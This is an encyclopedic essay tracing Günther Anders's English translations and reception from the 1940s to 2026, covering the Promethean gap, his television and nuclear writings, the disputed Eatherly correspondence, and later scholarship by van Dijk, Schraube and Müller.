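# Günther Anders in English: translations and scholarship from the 1940s to 2026

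## Who Anders was and what English readers could read by 1965

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher of technology and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. His main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human* (*Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*), published in two volumes in 1956 and 1980, is about how machines affect the people who make and use them. Anders lived in the United States for fourteen years and could write in English, but he wrote nearly everything in German. The 1956 volume did not appear in full in English until December 2025. Readers without German had to rely on a talk on Rodin, an attack on Heidegger, two magazine extracts, a short book on Kafka and an essay on Beckett, all published between 1944 and 1965.

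### Life

Anders was born Günther Stern. His father was the psychologist William Stern, now known mainly for his work on the intelligence quotient. Anders studied under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical description of how things appear in experience), and under Martin Heidegger, and finished his dissertation in 1923. He was married to Hannah Arendt from 1929 to 1937. According to the historian Harold Marcuse, in *Günther Anders on the Web*, a Berlin editor with too many Sterns on his staff suggested that Stern call himself something different, so he took the name Anders, from the German word for "different".

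He had hoped for a university career, but the University of Frankfurt turned down his habilitation, the second thesis that a German scholar needs in order to teach. The young Theodor Adorno was among those who disparaged the thesis, which was on the philosophy of music. He found it too Heideggerian and musically superficial, as Enzo Traverso recounts in *Historical Materialism*. Anders turned to journalism instead. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933 he fled to Paris, and three years later he moved to the United States, where he stayed until 1950 (Dawsey 2026, in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*). In America he took menial jobs, including one in a Hollywood warehouse of historical costumes, and later lectured at the New School for Social Research in New York. He then settled in Vienna. He never held an academic post in Europe, and from the late 1950s he gave much of his time to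 the movement against nuclear weapons.

### The 1956 volume

Anders told his friend Herbert Marcuse in a letter that he had "cobbled together" the first volume of *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Pollman quotes the letter in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* and traces several chapters to drafts and odd jobs from Anders's years in America. The volume contains four essays: on shame before machines, on radio and television, on Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and on the atomic bomb. Anders's introduction mentions only three. The Beckett essay looks out of place among the four.

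Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, calls his method "occasional philosophy". He starts from a particular object or event, such as a television set, and moves to general questions. He grants that the result may look like a cross between metaphysics and journalism. He also openly exaggerates, arguing that some things stay invisible until somebody enlarges them and that nobody objects to microscopes for doing this. The comparison is somewhat too generous, because Anders offers no way to check his exaggerations as a biologist can check one microscope against another, though he does concede the danger of passing off caricatures as likenesses.

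The book's central idea is the Promethean gap (*prometheisches Gefälle*), the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. His example is the hydrogen bomb, whose makers know how to build it but cannot picture what it would do. Feeling lags too, since a bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people but no one can mourn that many. Anders also finds gaps between knowledge and conscience and, widest of all, between the device and the human body. He credits Marxists with noticing one case, the lag of ideas behind economic conditions, but thinks they mistook it for the whole phenomenon.

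Perhaps, Anders writes, products change too fast for any human being to keep pace, and the demand to keep up makes people ill. So rather than telling people to speed up, he asks philosophers to map the limits of imagination, feeling and responsibility, much as Kant had mapped those of reason. He describes an American bomber pilot who tried after the war to take in what he had done, failed, and fled to a monastery. A year later, newspapers quoted the pilot as saying, "I still don't get it."

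Promethean shame is how a person experiences the gap between device and body. The first essay opens with a diary entry of 11 March 1942. Anders had gone round a technical exhibition in California with an acquaintance he calls T., and soon began watching T. instead of the exhibits. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, stopped talking and put his hands behind his back. Anders took him to be ashamed of having brought such clumsy instruments as his hands among the machines. At bottom, he thought, T. was ashamed of having been born, whereas engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail.

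One man's posture is little evidence for such a large claim, and Anders answers three objections to the claim. The first is that people made these machines, so they ought to feel proud. Anders replies that hardly anyone did make them. Ninety-nine people in a hundred meet them as strange objects or as goods in a shop window, and a factory worker contributes too small a step to recognise himself in the result. The second objection is that nobody has ever observed this shame. Anders replies that ashamed people hide, and then hide their shame as well, for instance by pretending to be indifferent. This may be true, but it also makes the thesis very hard to refute.

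In his third and most important reply, Anders argues that T. is ashamed of *not* being a thing. A critic might say that T. merely illustrates what Marxists call reification, the reduction of people to things, but for Anders T.'s complaint is the opposite. T. has sided with the machines and judges himself by their standards. An American air force instructor did the same when he told his cadets that the human being was a "faulty construction", which makes sense only if one already thinks of people as a kind of equipment. By those standards, machines are the free and adaptable ones, because engineers can rebuild a device every day, while the rocket builder still has the body of a cave dweller.

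In the television essay, Anders calls a football match on the screen a "phantom" because it is neither properly present in the living room nor properly absent from it. Once organisers begin to arrange real matches so that they will broadcast well, the match becomes a "matrix", a mere mould for casting its own reproductions. When Anders presented some of this at a conference, someone called out that people were free to switch the set off. He denied that this helped, because whoever abstains still lives among viewers who take the phantom for the world, and among events already staged for them.

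The last essay concerns apocalypse blindness, the inability to grasp that all of humanity can now be killed. People have always known that every individual dies, but for Anders the new fact is that nobody might remain to remember them, so the past would vanish along with the future. He also denies that the bomb is a weapon in the ordinary sense. A weapon is a means to an end, and as Pollman quotes him, even the bomb's smallest effect would be larger than any political or military end it could serve.

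This helps explain why the book includes an essay on Beckett. Anders read *Waiting for Godot* as a fable about people who no longer have a history and go on existing although nothing leads anywhere. He called the essay "Being without Time", a jab at Heidegger's *Being and Time*.

### The English texts of the exile years

Anders published in English well before the German book appeared, under his old name, Stern. *Homeless Sculpture* (Stern, 1944), an essay on Rodin, printed a talk he had given at a gallery in Brentwood, California, on 13 March 1943, almost exactly a year after the visit with T. It appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, a likely journal for a pupil of Husserl, though Rodin was an unusual subject for it.

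Anders starts with the poet Rainer Maria Rilke, who had opened a famous lecture on the sculptor with the single word "things". Anders argues that this plain word moved the audience because the market had made everything exchangeable and things had lost their identity. People no longer lived with the machines they worked at, and they had not made the goods they lived with. Anders writes that if Rilke had been a philosopher, he would have said that there were "no 'things' any longer, but only machines and commodities".

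Rodin's sculptures show the same condition. Earlier sculptors worked for a niche in a church or a palace. After the French Revolution, church and court became much less important as patrons, and middle-class homes had no room for monuments. Rodin therefore made figures that belonged nowhere. He wanted *The Burghers of Calais* to stand without a pedestal on the grass of a public square, so that the town's boys could run about among the figures, but the municipality refused. He also made a great door, *The Gate of Hell*, with no building behind it. Stern blames the period for the failure, not Rodin, and ranks him above his contemporaries for having felt it.

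In the talk, Anders says that society around 1900 was "ashamed of its own mechanical mode of production" and covered its products with ornamental leaves and lilies. The theme of shame and machines therefore reached print in English in 1944, but as designers' embarrassment about the machine, whereas T. in the 1956 volume is embarrassed in front of it.

The second exile text, *On the Pseudo-Concreteness of Heidegger's Philosophy* (Stern, 1948), is much harder. It is a thirty-five-page article in the same journal about his former teacher, this time with "Anders" in brackets after his name. Heidegger had a reputation for bringing philosophy down to everyday life. He taught that one learns what a hammer is by hammering, not by staring at it. Anders accepts this for hammers but not for the tools of the 1940s, writing that "operating a modern machine, does not reveal it at all". A machine operator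 may not know what the machine is for, since its purpose lies in a system of industry and division of labour that he cannot see from where he stands. Heidegger never met this problem because he took his examples from the shoemaker's workshop.

Anders's second complaint is that Heidegger's human being is never hungry. Heidegger makes care, or concern, the basic feature of human existence without asking why people have to busy themselves at all. Heidegger's concreteness, Anders writes, "begins behind hunger and ends before economy and machine". Anders then sketches an account of time that begins with hunger. A living creature needs food that it does not yet have and must cross the distance to it. For Anders, time is the stretch between not having the food and having it, so a fed baby who falls asleep is, for the moment, outside time.

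He calls this distance a "fall" and gives the German, *Gefaelle*, in brackets. Eight years later he would use the same German word for the Promethean gap. A hungry creature closes the first distance by eating, whereas the Promethean gap, between people and their products, grows wider every day. A reader who knew only the 1948 article would therefore have met the critique of machines in outline and its key term, but with the term applied to something else.

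### Extracts and translations, 1956–1965

*The World as Phantom and as Matrix* (Anders 1956), translated by Norbert Guterman, appeared in the Winter 1956 issue of *Dissent*, an American magazine of the left. Its readers could therefore sample Anders's main work the year it was published. The argument begins with film, a mass product that many people consume together, which is wasteful for the manufacturer because a thousand spectators share a single copy. Radio and television solve this problem because each household buys its own receiver. The crowd becomes millions of separate customers, whom Anders calls mass-produced hermits.

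The essay deserves to be known for its next argument, that people turn themselves into mass men by consuming mass products. The viewer on his sofa is therefore a homeworker whose product is himself. Unlike an old-fashioned homeworker, he receives no wages and even pays for the equipment. Hitler needed rallies to dissolve individuals into a mass, but now each can be dissolved alone at home while believing he is enjoying his privacy. The argument depends on the premise that consumption forms the consumer, for which Anders offers little more than the German proverb that man is what he eats. He is more persuasive when he describes the television set as a "negative family table". The old living-room table made family members face one another, whereas the set lines them up side by side, facing elsewhere.

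He also lists nine consequences of having the world delivered to the house. For instance, viewers become eavesdroppers on events they cannot affect, and an event that can be repeated anywhere becomes a commodity. In the closing pages, Anders complains that broadcasters create false familiarity by presenting everything as an old chum. He also cites an American academic book that describes Socrates as "quite a guy".

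According to the editors' note, the *Dissent* article was a slightly condensed version of the first of three articles that Anders had published in the German review *Merkur*. So little was cut from the first article, but the other two were left out. In the book, the television essay has five parts and is well over a hundred pages long, compared with eleven pages in *Dissent*. The English text covers roughly the same material as the first part, and the separate parts on the phantom, on news and on the matrix are missing. Although "matrix" is in the title, the word appears in the body of the English article only as item eight in the list of consequences.

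Dissent's Spring issue carried *Reflections on the H Bomb*, a ten-page piece of the bomb essay, which runs to about ninety pages. It opens under the heading "The modern Infinite. Faust is dead", with the claim that modern man no longer regards God or nature as infinite, only his own power. The blog Aphelis, which has traced the publication history of Anders's nuclear writings, calls it a short excerpt.

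The first whole book by Anders in English was *Franz Kafka* (Anders, 1960), a 104-page volume translated by A. Steer and A. K. Thorlby and published in London by Bowes & Bowes. Hillary House issued it in New York the same year, according to Open Library's entry for *Franz Kafka* (1960). The German original dates from 1951 and goes back to a 1934 lecture, given when few people had heard of Kafka. The book was not a complete change of subject, since a footnote to Anders's 1948 article had already grouped Kafka with Heidegger as a writer who made estrangement from the world look like a distinction. But it had nothing to do with technology, and an English reader in 1960 would have had good reason to see Anders as a literary critic.

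The Beckett essay can only have strengthened that impression. Martin Esslin, the critic who coined the term "theatre of the absurd", included "Being without Time" in *Samuel Beckett: A Collection of Critical Essays* in 1965, where it appeared with other studies of Beckett rather than with Anders's essays on television and the bomb. By then, all the essays in the 1956 volume were at least partly available in English except the first of the four, on shame before machines.

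## The anti-nuclear writings and the Eatherly letters, 1957–1967

*Dissent* had printed only an excerpt from Anders's essay on the bomb. English readers got a fuller version of the argument in the early 1960s, from two short texts he wrote for the anti-nuclear movement and a book of his correspondence with a former air force pilot.

"Commandments in the Atomic Age" appeared in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 14 July 1957. "Theses for the Atomic Age" began as a handout for students. In February 1959 Anders taught a two-day seminar at the Free University of Berlin on the moral problems of the atomic age, and his students asked him to leave them something to discuss, according to the editors' account in a Spanish version, *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders 2019). His wife, the Californian Charlotte Zelka, translated both texts into English. The Theses appeared in the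 *Massachusetts Review* in spring 1962, and the Commandments in the book of Eatherly letters.

### The Commandments and the Theses

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders lists the thoughts a person should have on waking. The first is "Atom", a reminder that mankind is now "killable" as a whole, its past included. Anders thinks that time, which earlier generations hoped was an episode between two eternities, may turn out to be an episode between two nothingnesses, which would become one because nobody would be left to tell them apart. In the Theses he adds that our ancestors would die a second time. This is literally wrong, since an event that nobody remembers has still happened, but it explains why he counts the dead, along with the unborn, as members of an "international" of the generations.

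Anders again uses the Promethean gap to explain how anyone could let this happen, and now gives rough numbers. A person can repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten. Imagination and feeling normally restrain people, so that restraint fails just when the deed is largest. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too small to produce a reaction, and in the Theses Anders coins the word "supraliminal" for the effects of the bomb, which are too large to produce one. He also calls modern people inverted utopians because they cannot imagine what they make, whereas ordinary utopians cannot make what they imagine.

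Anders therefore argues that people must stretch their imagination until it matches what they make, though he does not really expect them to succeed. In the Theses, he argues that failing is still useful, because each failure makes us wary of starting anything else whose effects we cannot fear.

When Anders writes of imagination, he mostly means fear. He thought people were living in an age of inability to fear, not the age of anxiety that commentators in the 1950s liked to describe. He wanted a fear that would drive people into the streets, not under the bed, and that would extend to everyone, including future generations. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his line "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself". People may not be able to live this way. *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, Costello's 2014 dissertation on Anders as an activist, cites a campaigner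 of the 1960s who said that "if we lived in fear of the bomb we couldn't function".

Anders blames part of this calm on the division of labour. People leave the bomb to politicians and generals, much as they leave a toothache to a dentist, and so feel excused from worrying about it. Anders objects that nobody is an expert on the end of the world. The people in charge cannot imagine it any better than the rest of us, so they have no special right to decide about it.

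Several of the Commandments are about words. Anders says the test explosions should not be called experiments, because an experiment stays inside its laboratory and these had already contaminated Japanese fishermen. He is less convincing on deterrence. He tells readers not to believe that anyone builds a thing solely in order not to use it, since no such thing has ever existed. But a weapon can deter without being used, and Anders himself allows that a mere threat has sometimes been enough.

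The Theses contain a better argument. The philosopher Karl Jaspers had held that only the threat of total annihilation kept totalitarianism in check. Anders replies that political systems keep changing, whereas an atomic war would rule out any further change. He adds that the threat is itself totalitarian, because it turns the planet into a concentration camp with no exit. Jaspers could answer that the threat makes war less likely, but Anders is right that extinction, unlike tyranny, is irreversible.

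Anders condenses the Commandments into a single rule: people should own and use only those things whose built-in principles they could adopt as their own. He adapts this from Kant, who taught that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In his view, an official in the atomic field who searched his heart would find nothing particularly evil there, and should examine his instruments instead.

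The last commandment addresses a problem that would remain even if governments destroyed every bomb: people would still know how to build one. Anders thinks blueprints are as indestructible as Plato's ideas. He therefore argues that the aim must be never to use the bomb, rather than to have none, and that people must make this decision again every day.

### The pilot in Waco

Anders believed nobody could fully do all this, so an example of someone who had tried would help. Costello argues that Anders went looking for such a person. In 1958 he had spoken in Yaizu, the home port of the *Lucky Dragon*, a fishing boat contaminated four years earlier by fallout from an American bomb test. The ship's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, had died, and by some estimates 15,000 people demonstrated in the small town. Anders wondered how to move people in towns that had not lost someone like Kuboyama.

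Anders had earlier used an example from the other side, the bomber pilot in the 1956 volume who fled to a monastery. This was probably the story that the journalist Robert Jungk, a fellow campaigner, later reported to be a myth; the airman had become the director of a chocolate factory.

In the spring of 1959, Anders read in *Newsweek* about Claude Eatherly. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly, a twenty-six-year-old Texan, had flown the weather plane *Straight Flush* over Hiroshima and sent the go-ahead to the *Enola Gay*, which dropped the bomb. After leaving the air force in 1947 he worked for an oil company in Houston, forged cheques, twice tried to kill himself, and held up shops with a toy pistol, sometimes leaving without the money. He was now in a veterans' hospital in Waco. *Newsweek* quoted a psychiatrist who thought that Eatherly wanted society to punish him for a "self-imagined" wrong.

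Anders wrote to Eatherly on 3 June, and the letter opens *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders 1962). He objects that Hiroshima was not imaginary. He argues that Eatherly had served as a screw in a machine and could not see what it would do, so he was "guiltlessly guilty", a condition Anders thought earlier ages had not known. In his view, the doctors were treating Eatherly's reaction as the illness when they should have been asking about the deed. He also thought Eatherly could not hope to get over it. "How should one repent 200,000?" Anders asks. He thought nobody could, but that trying showed a conscience still at work. By this measure, he considered Eatherly healthier than President Truman, who had said in public that he felt no pangs. Anders explains the robberies in the same way. Because people insisted on calling Eatherly innocent, he committed acts they would at least recognise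 as crimes.

Eatherly replied nine days later. He wrote that people could no longer leave moral questions to a party, a church or the state, and would have to re-examine "our willingness to surrender responsibility for our thoughts and actions". He asked Anders to work out the implications with him by post.

The American edition contains 71 letters, of which Eatherly wrote 28 and Anders 39. Anders also gave Eatherly a good deal of direction. He proposed a message to the people of Hiroshima, supplied the wording, and offered to send it in Eatherly's name. In July 1959, a group of women scarred by the bomb wrote to Eatherly that they bore him no enmity and thought of him as another victim of war. When Bob Hope's production company offered to film Eatherly's life, Anders warned him at length about Hollywood. Anders also edited the letters, though he says he added only paragraph breaks and small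 words such as "but" and "however".

By the time the book appeared, Eatherly's case had become political. He walked out of the hospital in October 1960, the police caught him, and in January 1961 a court committed him against his will. Anders wrote an open letter to President Kennedy contrasting Eatherly with Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who had organised deportations to the death camps. Anders argued that Eichmann used his orders as an excuse, while Eatherly insisted on taking responsibility for what he had done under orders.

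In his foreword, Jungk extends the diagnosis to whole countries. He argues that atom bombs strike back at those who use them, and that the people who plan for millions of deaths are the real madmen. Bertrand Russell wrote a preface, which the Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 60767* (2014) dates to 30 August 1961. He says that no unbiased reader of the letters could honestly doubt Eatherly's sanity, and that the authorities had punished Eatherly solely for repenting.

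### The dispute over Eatherly

Some reviewers believed the whole story. A British magazine notice, *Selected Books (3)*, wrongly placed Eatherly in the crew that bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, called him one of the key figures of the age, and misidentified Anders as Australian.

Bryden (1962) was much less impressed in *The Myth of Major Eatherly*, published in the *Spectator* that February. He doubted that Anders deserved the title of philosopher, since his kind of philosophy had lately been more at home "in pulpits than in schools of logic". He objected that Anders, Jungk and Russell had pronounced Eatherly sane without meeting him, and that Anders, in Vienna, could hardly know which drugs the doctors in Waco were prescribing. His main charge was that Anders was using Eatherly as a cog in a campaign against turning people into cogs, and he thought the plan to parade this unhappy man before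 the world "revoltingly cruel".

Bryden also criticized the authorities. Eatherly had written that his brother and his doctor spoke of political pressure to keep him in hospital, and nobody had explained why a voluntary patient could not leave. Yet even Bryden repeated part of the legend, writing that Eatherly had led the raid on Nagasaki.

The American journalist William Bradford Huie spent eighteen months checking such claims for *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964). He searched air force records, consulted the Veterans Administration, and interviewed Eatherly's friends and family. Time's *Atom-Age Martyr* lists what he found. Eatherly never dropped a bomb in the war and flew back from Hiroshima without seeing the explosion. He left the air force after cheating in an examination, and then became involved in a plot to invade Cuba. His wife said that he slept soundly, although according to the legend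 he woke up screaming at night. Huie concluded that Eatherly had resented the glory that went to the crew of the *Enola Gay*, and that his odd crimes brought him the attention he had missed.

*Time*'s reviewer credited Huie with destroying the myth but thought he enjoyed it too much. The reviewer concluded that Eatherly seemed "more used than using" and that without Hiroshima he would have been one more anonymous neurotic. *The Spectator*'s "The Hero and the Villain" (1964) accepted almost all of Huie's case. Its reviewer noted that Eatherly had not flown on the day of the Nagasaki raid, and added that, as far as anyone could tell, he had never felt serious guilt. The claim about guilt goes further than the evidence, because sound sleep and a wish for recognition are compatible with a bad conscience.

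Anders had already answered the most obvious correction in 1961, when a reader of the *New Statesman* complained that Russell had called Eatherly the man who dropped the bomb, and Russell asked Anders to deal with it. Anders admitted the mistake but told Russell that, morally, it made no difference whether Eatherly released the bomb or gave the signal to release it. According to Costello, Anders began a rebuttal of Huie, *Debunking the Debunker*, but never finished it, and British newspapers cut or ignored his letters. When Galveston police arrested Eatherly in March 1964 after another toy-gun robbery, Anders blamed Huie's book. He thought it had branded Eatherly a swindler and driven him to seek refuge in an institution.

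Ronnie Dugger, a journalist who knew and liked Eatherly, gave a fairer portrait in *Dark Star* (1967). He showed, for instance, that Eatherly cheated in the examination in a way that almost guaranteed he would get caught, a detail missing from Huie's account. Dugger also largely refuted the charge that Eatherly committed his crimes for the publicity, and saw both vanity and genuine concern in his work for peace. George P. Elliott reviewed all three books together in Commentary's *The Eatherly Case* and found each "somewhat less bad than the one before it". He thought Anders "demonstrably wrong about Eatherly" but right about the larger issues that Hiroshima raised, and Huie wrong about Hiroshima.

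Later scholars have been more interested in what Anders was trying to do. *Vertrauen, Verständnis, Freundschaft* (2018), an article in *Behemoth*, treats the letters as an attempt by both men to recover some power to act politically. Costello is more critical, finding that Anders's effort to reveal the true Eatherly came uncomfortably close to constructing him. In a private letter of 1961, Anders worried that an autobiography might ruin "the picture of Claude" that readers had formed, and before the two men met in Mexico in 1962, he proposed that they rehearse Eatherly's "part" in a filmed interview. Costello concludes that Eatherly was not strong enough as a campaign symbol. By the end of 1965, Anders was writing to Eatherly about Vietnam instead.

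The story still circulates despite having been debunked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026) opens with Eatherly's flight and presents his later anguish as fact.

### What Anders needed from Eatherly

The claims that Eatherly dropped the bomb and that he flew to Nagasaki are false. The claim that he was never mentally ill is almost certainly false too, since neither Huie nor Dugger doubted that he had periods of insanity and, by their accounts, Eatherly didn't doubt it either. Whether guilt over Hiroshima caused his troubles is unresolved.

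Much of Anders's argument does not depend on Eatherly. Anders published the Commandments two years before he wrote to Eatherly in Waco, and his claim that mankind is killable depends on the bombs, whatever one pilot felt about them. Anders was right that it hardly matters who pressed the button. He was writing about people who each contribute a small step to something they cannot see, and a man who checks the weather and flies home is a better example of this than a bombardier.

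But Anders also told Eatherly that Eatherly had proved a person can serve as a screw in the machine and still keep his conscience alert, so the rest of us must be able to do it too. That argument depends on a real man whose distress came from Hiroshima. If Huie was right, the proof fails, and on Dugger's account it is muddled at best.

Most of the other airmen seem to have been no more troubled than after an ordinary raid, and Anders interpreted their calm as suppression. Bryden objected that they were as rational as Eatherly and had reached a different judgement. Costello cites the literary scholar Paul Fussell, who as an infantryman expected to take part in the invasion of Japan and felt profound relief when the bombs made it unnecessary. Someone can picture the dead and still think the alternative was worse, and Anders offers no way of telling such a person from one who has failed to imagine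 them.

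## Scholarship in English before the main book was translated, 1968–2024

By 1967, when Dugger published his portrait of Eatherly, Anders had turned to the Vietnam War. He sat that year as a juror on Bertrand Russell's tribunal on American conduct in Vietnam, and the tribunal's bulletin published his "Vietnam Parables" in English. Very little more of his work appeared in English after that. *Torturing things until they confess* (Schraube, 2005) lists everything by Anders then available in English, only seventeen items. Four of them, none from *The Obsolescence of the Human*, were new after 1965: the parables, an article on his own Kafka book (1969), an essay in a volume honouring Russell (1972), and "My Jewish Identity" in the magazine *Jewish Currents* (1985).

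Costello reports that Anders never finished *Debunking the Debunker*, his reply to Huie about Eatherly. But Schraube's list includes a seven-page article of that title in *Monthly Review* for June 1964, so some version of it did reach American readers.

Academic books in English rarely mentioned Anders, and sometimes criticised him when they did. In their 1993 book on the German left, Andrei Markovits and Philip Gorski accused him of relativising the Holocaust by comparing it with the nuclear threat. Dawsey's doctoral dissertation proposal, *History after Hiroshima* (2004), rejects the charge. Dawsey argues that Anders wanted people to understand Auschwitz and Hiroshima together but never equated them. For Anders, Auschwitz had shown that all people can be exterminated, and the bomb showed that humanity as a whole can be.

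### Van Dijk and philosophical anthropology

The first book about Anders in English was van Dijk's *Anthropology in the age of technology* (2000), which Frans Kooymans translated from the 1998 Dutch original. Van Dijk taught moral philosophy and the philosophy of technology at Twente, in the Netherlands, until he retired in 1998. He came to Anders through an interest in the ethical and theological side of technology.

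The book has seven chapters. After an introduction, van Dijk gives a portrait of Anders and explains his core ideas. The next three chapters compare him with academic philosophers in general, Heidegger in particular, and the participants in the debate about technology. The last chapter is an evaluation. This plan suited readers who had heard of Heidegger but not of Anders, his pupil.

"Anthropology" in the title means philosophical anthropology, a branch of German philosophy concerned with what sort of creature a human being is. Anders learned it from Max Scheler, whose assistant he was in 1926. In volume 2 of *The Obsolescence of the Human*, he described his work as a "philosophical anthropology in the age of technocracy", and van Dijk's title is almost the same.

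In the late 1920s Anders gave a lecture to the Kant societies of Hamburg and Frankfurt on what Dawsey, altering van Dijk's translation, calls "The Unworldliness of Humanity". Anders argued that human beings have no fixed nature and live in a godless world ruled by chance, and that their freedom consists in having to make a world of their own. Dawsey thinks the idea anticipated Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that people are condemned to be free.

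The 1956 essay on shame describes a reversal of Anders's earlier view that people were free because nothing had settled what they must be. At the exhibition in California in 1942, he took his acquaintance T. to believe that machines had this freedom and human beings did not. Dawsey calls the critique of technology "incomprehensible" without the earlier anthropology. That is too strong, since readers of *Dissent* could follow the television essay without it. But the anthropology does explain why Anders took T.'s behaviour so seriously, as T. was ashamed of being the kind of creature that Anders had thought uniquely free.

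The Dutch edition had a subtitle, dropped from the English one, about the "antiquatedness" of man and the call for "moral imagination". The subtitle gives the remedy as much weight as the diagnosis, so van Dijk presents Anders as a moralist who wants something from his readers, and not only as a prophet of doom.

*Günther Anders. Antropologie in het tijdperk van de techniek* (1999) was a two-page notice of van Dijk's original in the journal *Tijdschrift voor Filosofie*. In America, Dawsey credited van Dijk with beginning to introduce Anders to North Americans. He also complained that scholarship on Anders, most of it German, explained Anders's ideas carefully but put his life into a separate chapter, although the ideas were responses to particular events. Dawsey does not name van Dijk here, but van Dijk's book is laid out this way. It is also expensive, at $149 for the 194-page paperback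 from Brill, its present publisher.

### Schraube's objection

Ernst Schraube, who compiled the list of English texts, works at Roskilde University in Denmark. His article is short, but it contains the most searching criticism of Anders's method published in English during these years.

The title comes from volume 2. Ancient seers read the future in the entrails of sacrificed animals, and Anders thought that people today should read it in their devices. If the devices did not reveal what sort of people they would produce, he thought, one had to torture them until they confessed. Schraube admires this approach. He notes that students of technology such as Langdon Winner and Bruno Latour later made it respectable to ask what politics or "scripts" an object contains, and he thinks nobody has asked as persistently as Anders.

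But Anders spends much less time on the people who use the objects. Schraube's example is Anders's analysis of pachinko, a Japanese gambling machine that people sit at for hours. Anders wonders what draws the player to it and writes, "Let's ask the man himself." He then asks the player almost nothing and goes straight on to explain how technology has changed work. Schraube calls this "pseudo-concreteness", the same fault Anders had found in Heidegger in 1948.

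The objection also applies to the diary entry about T., because Anders inferred T.'s shame from his lowered eyes and hidden hands. Schraube allows some exceptions, among them Anders's visits to radiation victims in hospital and his letters to Eatherly. The visits are the better example, because Anders supplied so many of Eatherly's words that the correspondence is doubtful evidence that Anders was listening.

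Schraube argues that a theory of the gap between making and imagining needs to include what people think and feel when they use machines, because the gap can only close in somebody's mind. He does not conclude that Anders was a determinist who thought machines simply shape people, although Anders sometimes wrote that way. Anders worried about the loss of freedom, which would make no sense if people had never had any.

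### Müller's *Prometheanism*

Christopher John Müller discovered Anders in 2012, while writing a doctoral thesis, through an English version of "The Pathology of Freedom", an essay from the 1930s. Four years later, in *Prometheanism*, Müller (2016) published the first full English translation of "On Promethean Shame", with notes. It was the only essay in the 1956 volume that had not yet appeared in English even in part. *Dissent* had printed parts of Anders's philosophy of technology sixty years before, so the claim in the abstract of *Prometheanism* that it had never been translated is too strong.

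The translation let people who had no German quote the essay and argue about it. The media theorist Christian Fuchs quotes and discusses it at length in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. He takes from it a sequence in which people first lose control of the means of production, then feel "shame at not being a thing", and finally degrade themselves before the things they have made. Fuchs writes that Anders was here taking up Marx's idea of alienation and the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács's idea of reification.

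He also retells the essay's story about Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander in the Korean War, in which a computer calculates whether the United States should intervene. The computer could take only data that "did not offer any resistance to quantification", so the destruction of lives and countries went in as figures of profit or loss. Anders objects that the moral question had disappeared before the calculation started, and that people then accepted the result as an answer to it.

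Müller's own chapters apply Anders's ideas to digital technology. They cover transhumanism (the project of improving human beings through technology), the numbing effect of convenient devices, and users' unpaid work. The last chapter is called "Invisible Monsters: Your Smartphone Is an Atom Bomb".

Müller starts from the way people may feel lost, or naked, or as if they were missing a hand, when their phone's battery dies or the signal drops. He takes this as evidence that the phone has become part of how they see themselves and that they mistake its powers for their own. The example is good but not quite what Anders described, because T. was embarrassed in front of machines and Müller's phone user is distressed at being without one. Müller could reply that both have come to regard the unassisted human being as inadequate. But dependence on a tool need not involve shame, since a short-sighted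 man who has lost his glasses feels helpless without being ashamed of having been born.

The inverted utopia of the Theses, the condition of people who cannot imagine what they make, connects the chapters. Müller applies this idea to the phone, whose owner can look at it all day without seeing the data it collects, the companies that receive the data, or how it selects what he sees of the world. Anders said of such objects that "they appear to be less than they are". People have less reason to look into them when they work smoothly.

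Müller compares the smartphone to the bomb. Nuclear weapons, Müller argues, created the first "we" that excludes nobody, because everyone on earth is exposed to them, but they left the decision to use them to very few people. Networked devices likewise connect everybody while giving most of the power to the firms that own the services. Nobody voted on this, and Müller adds that there has been no referendum on artificial intelligence either.

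Anders's comparison with the microscope offers an answer to anyone who calls this a wild exaggeration. Müller quotes a version of it in which someone who enlarges a virus a million times and shows what it does is not exaggerating the danger but making it visible for the first time. This answer works for hidden data collection, which is real and which most users do not see. It works less well for the atom bomb in Müller's title, because a microscope enlarges everything in its field equally, whereas the comparison with the bomb emphasises two similarities, invisibility and concentrated control, and leaves out the biggest difference. People can regulate a phone company or throw the phone away, but they cannot undo an extinction. Anders's own argument against Jaspers depended on that difference.

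### Shorter translations and other studies

"The Pathology of Freedom", the essay that led Müller to Anders, grew out of the lecture on unworldliness. It came out in French in 1936–37, and the 2009 English version is an indirect translation from the French. English readers could then see for the first time what Anders had thought about human freedom before he wrote about machines.

Harold Marcuse, a historian and grandson of Herbert Marcuse, had been trying to interest such readers for some years. He put up a web page on Anders in February 2000 because he had found almost nothing about him online. Its counter recorded 759 visits between September 2001 and August 2002, only about two a day.

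*The life and work of Günther Anders* (2014), edited by Günter Bischof, Jason Dawsey and Bernhard Fetz, contains ten essays about Anders and three texts by him: "The Émigré", which was newly translated, "The Pathology of Freedom" and the Theses. Some references date the book to 2015, but the library record has 2014, and the contents page gives 2014 for the new translation. Bischof and colleagues present the volume as an attempt to recover the man whom the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy called "the most neglected German philosopher of the twentieth century". In one essay, Konrad Paul Liessmann, a leading Austrian scholar of Anders, describes him as philosophy's outsider, who would not commit to any school, genre or institution.

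Müller translated "The Obsolescence of Privacy", from volume 2, for the journal *CounterText* in 2017. Müller and Mellor then edited *Utopia Inverted* (2019), a special issue of the journal *Thesis Eleven*. In that issue, the political theorist Elke Schwarz uses Anders to examine talk of artificial intelligence as an incredible miracle or an incredible horror, arguing that such talk distracts from the responsibility of the people who produce the technology. She argues, on philosophical rather than empirical grounds, that moral responsibility is a capacity that can atrophy, and that people must exercise their moral imagination to keep it. This is very close to what Anders asked for in the Commandments.

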